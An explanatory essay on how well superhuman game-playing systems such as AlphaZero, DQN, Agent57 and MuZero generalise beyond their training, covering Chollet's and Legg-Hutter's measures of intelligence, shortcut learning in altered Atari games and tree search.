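# What superhuman game-playing systems show about generalisation beyond the training domain

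## What it means for a game-playing system to generalise

Game-playing systems are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go or Atari video games. For decades, the knowledge of what makes a position good came largely from people, and the machine supplied fast calculation. Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Later systems acquire most of their knowledge through machine learning. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Experts had expected play at that level to take at least another ten years, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026).

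Chess and Go are closed games. Their rules, legal moves and winning conditions are fixed and complete, so a computer can simulate play and score it automatically. A program is superhuman at a closed game if it plays better than the best humans under stated match conditions. Superhuman play alone does not show how well the program generalises, meaning how well it performs on cases that differ from those in its training.

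A neural network that plays Go better than any person cannot play chess at all, because its inputs cannot represent a chess position and its outputs cannot represent a chess move. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) encoded a Go position as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points and gave the network 362 possible moves, one for each point of the board and one for passing. Their chess network took in 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and chose among 4,672 moves. The same algorithm, AlphaZero, trained both networks with almost the same settings and reached superhuman strength in both games. The claim that AlphaZero plays both Go and chess therefore applies only to the algorithm, since each network it has produced plays a single game.

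### How such a system learns

AlphaZero was trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, takes an action. The situation then changes, and the agent sometimes receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. In chess the reward can come once, at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The algorithm estimates which moves were good from the results of very many games, so nobody has to label them.

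Game-playing agents rely mainly on two quantities, the policy and the value. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action. It is close to random at the start of training, and by the end it gives most of the probability to a few strong moves. The value estimates the expected result from a position. If an agent wins 80% of its games from a position and loses 20%, the correct value of that position is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In many systems, a neural network computes both. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training.

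A system learning a two-player game also needs an opponent. In self-play it plays against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength and can play as many games as the computers can run. The training distribution is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each occurs. In self-play, the agent's own moves determine this distribution. As the copies improve, legal positions that arise only from odd or clumsy play become rarer and may almost disappear from training. An opponent with an unusual style can therefore take a program outside its training distribution without any change to the rules.

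### Two things to reuse, four distances from training

Claims that a game-playing system "generalises" often conflate two kinds of success. The first is reuse of the trained network, in which researchers test a network on a new task using the weights it learned on another. The test is zero-shot if the network gets no further training on the new task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, two neighbouring fields in which the agent may play several rounds in the new setting to adjust before it is scored. The distinction matters because if a network needs a week of practice on the new task, its success may come more from that practice than from its earlier training.

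The other kind is reuse of the learning method. Researchers apply the same algorithm to a new task and train a new network from scratch, so nothing the old network learned carries over. Success is evidence about the algorithm, and partly about the people who fitted the task to it by writing the simulator, encoding the moves as numbers and deciding what earns a reward.

The new task may also be closer to the old one or further from it. For each of the two kinds of reuse, the table shows the relevant test at each of four distances.

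| | New positions of the same game | An altered version of the game | A different game | A task that is not a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained network** | Play from positions absent from training | Play the same network under changed rules, scoring or appearance | Test the network on another game, with or without further training | Test the network on, say, a problem in mathematics |
| **Learning method** | Train a new network on a different set of positions | Train a new network on the altered version | Train a new network on the other game | Recast the task as moves with a score, then train a new network |

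The columns are only roughly ordered, and "altered version" covers several kinds of change. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes changes in the reward from changes in the dynamics, the rules that determine how one situation leads to the next. In chess, counting stalemate as a win changes only the reward, while forbidding pawns from ever advancing two squares changes only the dynamics. An experimenter can also leave both alone and change only what the agent observes, such as the colours on a screen. A person would barely notice the new colours but would need a few games to get used to the new pawn rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of a trained network.

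### The generalisation gap

For the trained network there is a standard measure. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap of a policy π as

gap(π) = expected score of π on the training distribution − expected score of π on the test distribution

"Expected" means the average over all the cases in the distribution, weighted by how often each occurs. A common example is Procgen, a suite of video games in which a program generates each level from a number. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels. Much RL research has not separated training cases from test cases at all. Kirk and colleagues point out that the common Atari benchmark evaluated an agent on exactly the environment in which it had trained, so the gap between training and test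 performance was zero by definition.

Suppose an agent learns a small board game by playing a fixed opponent from 1,000 starting positions, and wins 95% of its games from them. From new starting positions drawn in the same way, it wins 90%. Its generalisation gap is 5 percentage points, and it has clearly learned more than a list of answers. The experimenter then changes one rule, so that a certain piece can no longer move backwards. The agent now wins 20%, a gap of 75 points. Its weights are the same in both tests, so the size of an agent's generalisation gap depends on the test chosen.

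The 75-point drop also cannot be attributed entirely to a failure to generalise, because the altered game may be harder to win. One check is to train a new agent from scratch on the altered game. If the new agent wins 93%, the new rule barely changed the difficulty, and the old network's losses come almost entirely from learned strategies that no longer work. The same result would show that the learning method still works after the change, which is the case in the lower row of the table. If the new agent wins only 40%, much of the drop comes from the game being harder. Another useful comparison is the win rate of random moves. If that is about 20%, the old network's training gives it no advantage in the altered game.

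Kirk and colleagues warn that a small gap between training and test scores is informative only alongside a good score, since an agent that moves at random does equally badly everywhere and is likely to have a gap near zero. The gap also loses its meaning when the two scores are on different scales, as when one game awards points in hundreds and another in ones. They recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. Someone choosing an agent for an unfamiliar setting might still reasonably prefer one that scores 80% in training and 78% in testing to one that scores 99% and 82%, because the second agent's score has already dropped by 17 percentage points.

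### Skill and the acquisition of skill

The generalisation gap is a measure of the trained network. François Chollet (2019), who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that anyone interested in intelligence should judge something else. He objected to the habit of comparing machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, especially board games and video games.

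When a person plays chess well, their skill is indirect evidence of a general ability to learn, because they learned the game in a limited number of hours with a mind that must also handle everything else in life. A machine can reach the same skill in ways that people can't, and its skill is then not good evidence of a general ability to learn.

A system can become skilled at a game through built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors, or through practice. The version of the chess program Stockfish that AlphaZero played relied on built-in knowledge. It evaluated positions by handcrafted features such as pawn structure and king safety, and drew on a tuned book of openings, so much of the intelligence in its play belonged to its developers. TechTalks' *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of Chollet's paper for general readers, illustrates practice with OpenAI's networks for the video game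 Dota, which needed 45,000 years' worth of play to reach a professional level and would perform much worse if the rules changed slightly. In the extreme case, a table that stored a good move for every possible situation would play without fault but would not generalise at all. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a developer can bring a system to almost any level at a fixed task, so that level does not show how the system would manage a task it was neither designed nor trained for.

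Chollet concluded that a measure of intelligence should look at how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and should charge it for what it started with and for the practice it received. His formula, stripped of its weights and of an average over possible courses of training, comes to this:

intelligence ≈ average over a range of tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

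Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system could not have got from the best solution to its training cases. If the test repeats the training, this term is close to zero and the score is very low, however well the system plays. Chollet defines all the terms in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general procedure can calculate that length, so researchers can use the formula to guide test design but not to compute a score.

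The definition fits the two kinds of reuse. Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces for a given task. For AlphaZero, these are the training algorithm and the finished Go network. On this view, asking how intelligent the Go network is would be a mistake, since it has stopped learning. Chollet also grades generalisation by breadth. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases of a known task, such as new positions in the same game. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. For games, he proposed testing systems on altered versions of existing titles.

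Chollet's definition has critics, some of them sympathetic. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Most of what Chollet says about games requires only this weaker claim. Chollet also began ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, to put his definition into practice. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar interactive games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle, the same complaint that Chollet made about chess.

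Game-playing systems can also be defended on Chollet's own terms. If the algorithm is what should be judged, AlphaZero looks considerably more general than any of its trained networks. Silver and colleagues list only a few pieces of built-in knowledge: the rules, an encoding that matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games. The algorithm was given no openings or piece values, yet it acquired superhuman skill at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Priors are in the denominator of Chollet's formula, so a method that acquires several skills from few priors must have some generality by his standard. Plaat similarly describes the history of the field as a move from methods that depend on knowledge of one game to methods that learn for themselves what matters in many, and calls the result "somewhat more general intelligence".

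How much generality the chess network shows depends first on experience, the other term in the denominator. It trained on 44 million games, about two hundred times the 219,000 or so that a person would finish by playing ten a day for sixty years. Chollet counts this as skill gained through data. The AI researcher Rich Sutton would be less troubled, since in his view, as TechTalks reports it, research should pursue the methods that improve as data and computing power grow. Chollet's formula is less clear on the point than his prose, because it measures experience as information, and games that a program generates from the rules arguably contain little information beyond the rules themselves. Generating them takes computation, which the formula leaves out. Later work using the idea has tended to include cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares systems by cost as well as accuracy,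 and finds that some with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

The reply is also limited by the range of tasks. Chess, shogi and Go are all two-player games on a grid, with every piece in view and an exact simulator. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020) observes that games are an artificial subset of what people deal with, and that they attract researchers partly because they generate data so fast. Chollet remarked in 2019 that AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. His remark described the evidence at the time, and later evidence could overturn it without affecting his definition.

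## Atari: one learning method, a separate network for each game, and what happens when the game is changed

Chess, shogi and Go are similar enough that a method which masters all three may still be quite specialised. The games of the Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977, differ much more. In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Ms. Pac-Man is a chase through a maze, and Skiing is a timed downhill run between gates. All are closed games, because the program on the cartridge fixes the rules and keeps the score. A modern computer can run that program up to a hundred times faster than the console did.

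In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented software that gives a learning agent access to hundreds of Atari games in a single format. The agent receives the 160 by 210 pixel screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in score as its reward. They worried that researchers who test a supposedly general algorithm on a handful of problems tend to adjust it to suit those problems, and that the published score leaves out the expert effort a new problem would require. They therefore wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent situations met in practice, and created by an independent party. Commercial video games meet the last condition well because their designers did not have learning algorithms in mind.

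Bellemare and colleagues also proposed a way to check that a method wasn't tailored to the games it was developed on. They designed and tuned their own methods on five games, then ran them on 50 others, ideally only once. The researchers did no tuning on these 50 games, but the agents still trained on them. An agent played 5,000 training episodes of each test game before the 500 episodes that counted. The standard Atari test therefore measured reuse of the learning method from the start. The precaution was useful immediately, because one of their methods, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and far worse on the others.

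### Intelligence as a sum over environments

The idea that a general agent should do well at many different tasks also has a mathematical form. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ over all μ in E of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ]

Here Υ (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, and μ is an environment, meaning anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment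 with a 10-bit description counts eight times as much as one that needs 13 bits.

The weights must be unequal, because E is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to weight by simplicity, based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. An agent that follows this principle should, on average, do well by their measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

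The formula gives a specialist like Deep Blue a low score. Deep Blue's V for chess is very high, but chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. For example, it would fail in an environment that rewards the agent whenever it presses a different button from the last one. A short program describes that environment, so its weight is large. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude agent which only keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would have a higher Υ than Deep Blue. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

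The definition applies to both the learning method and the trained network, since either can be the agent π. An agent's choices may depend on all its past observations and rewards, so an algorithm that starts from nothing and improves as it plays counts as one agent. A Breakout network that no longer learns counts as a different agent, and its universal intelligence would be low for the same reason as Deep Blue's, however good the algorithm that trained it.

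Υ, like Chollet's formula, cannot be calculated exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, observed that this makes a practical test hard to build, and any test has to use a finite sample of environments. Atari is one such sample, but an unrepresentative one. Bellemare and colleagues drew their 50 test games at random from 123 that met several conditions, including having a single-player mode and their own Wikipedia page. Results on the 50 support conclusions about similar games but provide little evidence about E as a whole. Every Atari game runs in 128 bytes of memory and was made to entertain people with human eyes and reflexes. Researchers also usually give each game equal weight, whereas the formula would give the simplest games the most. Testing on a few dozen games can reveal that a method depends on the quirks of one, but not how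 it would do at a task with no score or one where the agent cannot start again after a mistake.

### The deep Q-network

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) applied one learning method, the deep Q-network (DQN), to 49 of these games. Legg was one of the Google DeepMind team behind the paper, which cites his definition with Hutter where it describes a single algorithm for many tasks as a central goal of the field. An earlier version of DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), had already combined the method's two best-known ingredients, learning from raw pixels and replaying stored experience.

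The program first reduces each frame to an 84 by 84 image of brightness values and stacks the four most recent images. Four frames of Pong show both the ball's position and its direction, which a single frame can't show. The stack goes into a neural network whose first three layers scan for local patterns. The network outputs one number for each action the game allows, and games allow between 4 and 18 actions.

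Each of these numbers is an action value, written Q(s, a). It estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.99, so later rewards count for less. Once the network has good action values, the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest value. During training it must also try other actions, so it begins by acting entirely at random and ends up doing so 10% of the time.

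Nobody supplies the correct action values. The algorithm builds its own target for each one from the reward it just received and its estimate for the next situation:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the situation that followed. Suppose that in Pong the agent moves its paddle up and no point is scored, so r = 0, and that the best action value in the next situation is 0.7. The target is then 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693. If the network's estimate was 0.5, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the squared difference between the two numbers. When the agent does win a point, the estimates just before it rise first, then the ones before those, until the value of a good early move reflects a point that comes much later.

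Training a network on its own estimates is unstable, because an update that raises one value often raises the next target too, and the estimates can keep growing. DQN therefore computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only periodically.

Experience replay deals with a related problem. Successive frames are almost identical, and an agent that currently favours the left side of the screen gets little experience elsewhere, so learning only from recent play can keep it there. DQN stores its experience from the last million frames and learns from random batches of 32. Google Research's post *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off.

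Mnih and colleagues chose the settings through informal trials on five games, including Pong and Breakout, and used them unchanged on the other 44. The architecture also stayed the same except for the number of outputs. The system had little built-in knowledge: that the input is an image, what the score is, how many actions exist (but not what they do), and how many lives remain. During training, every positive reward was changed to +1 and every negative reward to −1, so that the same settings would work for games that award single points and games that award hundreds. As a result, the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one.

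They compared each result with a professional games tester and with random play:

normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes with the sound off. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored more than 75% of the human level, the paper's threshold for "human-level or above". The abstract's claim of a level comparable to the tester's "across a set of 49 games" is generous, since DQN missed that threshold on the other 20. DQN's best results relative to the tester came in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout, and its worst in Montezuma's Revenge, where, as Plaat notes, long stretches of play bring no reward.

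DQN's learning method succeeded across 49 Atari games, but Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, on about 38 days' worth of play. According to Plaat, a network trained for one game could not play another well.

The paper does contain some evidence about how the trained network handles a small departure from its training. The researchers showed their Space Invaders network situations from a person's play as well as from its own. The network's internal representations had a similar structure in both cases, so it could to some extent handle positions that its own play might not have produced. This evidence covers only new positions in an unchanged game, and it is weaker than a score because it shows how the network represents those positions rather than how well it plays them.

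### Agent57 and the human baseline

By 2020 the average score had become a poor measure of generality on Atari. The best agents scored more than 1,000% of the human baseline on many games, which raised their average, but learned almost nothing on a few others. R2D2, a descendant of DQN, beat the baseline on 52 of the 57 standard games, and AlphaZero's successor MuZero beat it on 51. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) set out to beat the baseline on all 57.

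Two problems accounted for most of the failures. In Skiing, the agent receives its time only at the end of the run, with five seconds added for every gate it missed, and must work out which of its many earlier actions led to the missed gates. In Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before its first reward. Random button-pressing almost never produces such a sequence, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

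An earlier agent, Never Give Up, addressed the second problem by adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent maximises r + β × n, where r is the game's reward, n measures novelty and β sets how much novelty counts. One network learns many policies (32 in Agent57), each with its own β and discount factor γ. Some mostly explore and others mostly collect points. Never Give Up trained them all equally, which wasted effort because a game like Pong needs little exploration and Montezuma's Revenge needs a lot.

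Agent57 added a controller that picks policies more often when they have recently scored well, so the balance between exploration and exploitation adapts to the game. Its designers also split the network's estimates into two parts, one for the game's reward and one for novelty, because a single estimate of such different quantities was unstable. To connect actions with distant results, they trained on longer sequences and allowed discount factors of up to 0.9999. An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps. DQN's discount factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps, or about seven seconds of play at 15 decisions a second. A factor of 0.9999 gives 10,000 steps, or about eleven minutes at the same rate.

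With one set of settings, Agent57 achieved a higher average score on each of the 57 games than the human baseline, a reference score from professional games testers. On Atari, "superhuman" usually means beating this baseline, not the best human players, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may understate what people can do. The result is still an advance for the learning method, because it is much harder to raise the minimum over 57 games than the average. But we learn nothing new about trained networks from it, since the agent again learned each game by playing that game.

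Agent57 also needed an enormous amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports its scores after 90 billion frames of each game, which is more than 47 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. In the maze game Alien, it averaged about 3,100 points after one billion frames and roughly 253,000 after 90 billion. MEME, the agent introduced in that paper, averaged about 41,000 after 200 million frames. By Chollet's standard, this improvement counts for more than a higher final score would, because it reduces the experience needed to reach a given skill. But 200 million frames is still more than five weeks of continuous play, while the tester in the DQN study had two hours.

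### What a network may learn instead of the game

Each agent was tested on the same game it had practised, and its network could have learned several quite different things that would produce these scores. The crudest is a memorised sequence of actions. If a game always starts in the same state and responds identically to identical actions, an agent can reach a high score by repeating a fixed list of button presses, without using the screen. The DQN researchers guarded against this by starting each test episode from a different random state and making 5% of the agent's actions random.

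Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers were evaluating agents in increasingly different ways. Under their protocol, the emulator has a one-in-four chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose, so a fixed sequence of actions soon fails.

Random interference does not rule out the subtler possibility of shortcut learning, in which the network learns a rule that works in training for the wrong reason. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the height of the paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. A network could therefore learn to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Both rules lead to nearly the same actions and the same reward, so the training algorithm does not favour tracking the ball.

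The reliable way to tell which of the two rules the network uses is to change the game so that the rules call for different actions. Inspecting the network does not settle the question. Maps of the parts of the screen that most affect its decisions in Pong look reassuring because they highlight the ball and both paddles, but they don't show which rule it follows.

A lower score on a harder version of a game, though, might reflect only the added difficulty. In 2018 Jesse Farebrother and colleagues found that DQN agents did not transfer to more complex versions of the games they had trained on. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, accept that finding but argue that such a lower score does not prove that the agent had learned the wrong thing. They therefore made the games easier, or changed them in ways a person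 would hardly notice.

### Agents on simplified Atari games

The source code of the original games is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues altered the console's memory while a game ran. In Pong, they removed the shortcut by holding the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. An agent that watches the ball should find this version no harder. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 220 such variations across more than 33 games. For the main experiment, they took agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games and tested them, without further training, on about 30 variations of 17 games.

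The table gives scores for DQN and two later learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA used a more complex network. Each pair gives the score on the original game, then on the altered one. In Pong and Boxing, the score is the agent's lead over its opponent, so a negative number is a loss.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
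| Boxing: agent's boxer coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The Pong result is the most informative, because the experimenters predicted it from a specific shortcut. DQN and PPO went from near-perfect wins to heavy defeats when their opponent was made easier to beat. In Boxing, changing the colour of the agent's own boxer turned a lopsided win into a narrow loss. Blüml and colleagues made an even smaller change in Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right, and DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475.

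The agents handled some changes well. DQN and PPO coped with red bricks in Breakout, though a red paddle and ball ruined their play. Two of the three algorithms in the table took full advantage of motionless enemies in Star Gunner, and IMPALA played almost as well after the change to Pong. Averaged over all the variations, IMPALA stayed above the human baseline.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs towards her joey and earns points for reaching it, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes one source of points, so some drop in score is expected. But the agents scored zero, which means they didn't reach the joey even though the way was clear. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to put punching enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Alternatively, the agents may have behaved erratically because they had never seen a screen without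 monkeys. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but either one would mean that the network had not learned to seek the joey wherever the route is open.

To check that the altered games were no harder, the researchers recruited about 130 people online, without selecting for skill at video games. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. Average human scores were higher on the altered version for 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that chase the player, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. On the same 15 variations, IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10, and the other algorithms did worse.

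This comparison shows that most of the variations are easy for people, which the argument about shortcuts requires. It is less conclusive about how people and machines compare. The participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the networks' weights were fixed. The participants were also beginners who always played the altered version last, so part of their improvement may be ordinary practice. A fairer test would let the agents train on the altered game for a while too, or measure only people's first attempts. The Pong agents' failure would still count against them in either case, since a person who understood the original game would need no practice to play against an opponent that stands still.

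The paper's title is broader than this experiment can support. A footnote limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task, and the evidence on that ability is strong. The experiment does not test whether the algorithms would learn the altered games if trained on them, though their record on 57 different original games suggests that they would.

### Whether narrow training is to blame

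A defender of reinforcement learning can accept all these results and blame the training data rather than the method. If an agent practises on only one version of Pong, nothing in its training requires it to tell the ball from the opponent's paddle. On this view, the remedy is to train on many versions.

To test this, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built two benchmarks, CoinRun (2019), a platform game with computer-generated levels, and Procgen (2020). Both let experimenters vary how many levels an agent trains on before it meets new ones. With few training levels, a network can succeed by memorising responses to each one. As the number grows, memorising becomes harder than learning a rule that works on every level. As expected, the performance gap between training levels and new levels narrowed as the number of training levels rose. However, agents still overfitted, doing much better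 on familiar levels, even with surprisingly large training sets.

These curves support the defender's main point. The same algorithm produced a network that generalised better, so an agent's failure on altered Atari games does not prove that its algorithm can only memorise. But the original objection was about how much experience an agent needs. Chollet's measure divides skill by experience, and an agent that needs a great many levels before it can handle a new one has increased both.

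More levels also help only with the things that differ between them. Blüml and colleagues cite work by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) to argue that generated levels do not by themselves prevent an agent from learning the wrong thing. Langosco's team trained agents on CoinRun levels that varied in every respect except one: the coin that earns the reward was always at the far end. When the team moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to cope with new obstacles but had also learned the wrong goal, because in training the coin had always been at the end of the level.

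In the HackAtari experiments, DQN, PPO and IMPALA all trained on the same unaltered Pong, but only IMPALA still won when the opponent stood still. This is further evidence that the rule an agent learns depends on the algorithm and network as well as the training data. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting experience and updating the network may help, but they did not isolate the cause.

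They also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, with their positions and sizes, instead of pixels. Recolouring barely affected these agents. The most robust of them, called SCoBots, choose actions using decision trees, which are branching lists of simple questions, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variations in the human study. Most changes to gameplay still hurt the object-based agents badly. The object descriptions give the agents some of the knowledge that a person brings to a new game, so their greater robustness comes partly from the designers and covers mainly the changes the designers had in mind.

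The evidence partly supports the defence. Narrow training explains much of the failure, and wider training reduces it. But designers must still decide what to vary, and an agent can't be expected to ignore a cue they didn't think to vary. This is manageable for a closed game, because the designers can generate as many versions as they like.

Altered versions of games are becoming easier to produce. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games to run directly on the chips used for training, with built-in modifications that range from new colours to different gameplay. *PlayTrain* (2026) has language models write game variants as JavaScript programs, including some that change only a game's appearance. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original Atari games and tests them on HackAtari's altered versions.

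These tools would also allow a more demanding experiment than those either side has relied on so far. Researchers could train an agent on many recoloured and rearranged versions of a game and hold out a whole kind of change, such as an opponent that behaves differently. If the agent coped, it would have learned something about the game that applied beyond the variations chosen for its training. If it handled new colours but failed against the new opponent, wider training would have extended the range of changes it could handle without changing how it fails outside that range. Blüml and colleagues similarly warn that once researchers start to build agents with their HackAtari benchmark in mind, good scores on it will no longer show that an agent can handle unexpected changes.

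## From AlphaGo to MuZero: what carried over between games and what had to be supplied

DQN and Agent57 choose each action directly from their network's output. In chess or Go, a move that looks strong may lead to a forced loss ten moves later, so DeepMind's board-game programs also search through possible continuations before they move. DeepMind built four such programs between 2016 and 2019: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each needed less knowledge of its game than the one before, and the last two learned several games.

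### How the network and the search improve each other

No computer can search Go exhaustively. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, puts the number of possible continuations on the order of 361^300, from about 361 possible moves at each of some 300 turns (*Eric Jang*, Dwarkesh Podcast). A neural network makes the search manageable. Given a position, it returns a policy, which directs the search to a few promising moves, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win. The value lets the search stop long before the end of the game, much as two good players can agree who has won without playing on.

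The programs use Monte Carlo tree search. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves the search has already examined until it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in the running average for every move on the path there.

At each position along the path, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

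score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have already taken the move, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all available moves. The value of c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, c grows with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

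Suppose c is 1, the search has made 100 visits, and values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Two moves stand out:

- Move A has Q = 0.55, P = 0.6 and N = 80. Its score is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.624.
- Move B has Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and N = 20. Its score is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 21 = 0.643.

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average. If B's average stayed at 0.50, B would get four simulations in a row before A's score was higher again. If B turned out better than expected, its Q would rise and the search would keep choosing it for longer. An untried move with P = 0.01 starts with a Q of 0 and scores only 0.1, so the search does not try it yet. This selectivity is why AlphaZero could beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

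After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities. A move that received 480 of the 800 simulations gets 60%. These search probabilities, written π, are usually better than the network's first proposal p, because they include what the search found further ahead. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ over all moves a of [ π(a) × log p(a) ] + λ × ‖θ‖²

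Here z is the final result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the value the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.6 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The second term is smallest when the network's proposal equals the search probabilities. The third term, scaled by a small constant λ, discourages large weights. The updated network then guides the next games of self-play, so each new search starts from better proposals.

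An algorithm that learns only from the final result has to work out which of several hundred moves contributed to it. Tree search gives the network a target to imitate at every move, which was described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as the method's great advantage. AlphaGo already combined networks with tree search, but training the network to imitate the search began with AlphaGo Zero.

### From Go to chess and shogi

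| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Expert games at the start of training | None | None | None |
| Hand-made features | Yes, specific to Go | None | None | None |
| Rules during search | Given | Given | Given | Learned, except the legal moves in the current position |
| Games | Go | Go | Chess, shogi, Go | Chess, shogi, Go, 57 Atari games (above the human baseline on 51) |
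| Networks | Separate policy and value networks | One network for both | One per game | One per game |
| Results | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Three-day version lost 40–60 to AlphaZero | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | Level with AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly stronger at Go |
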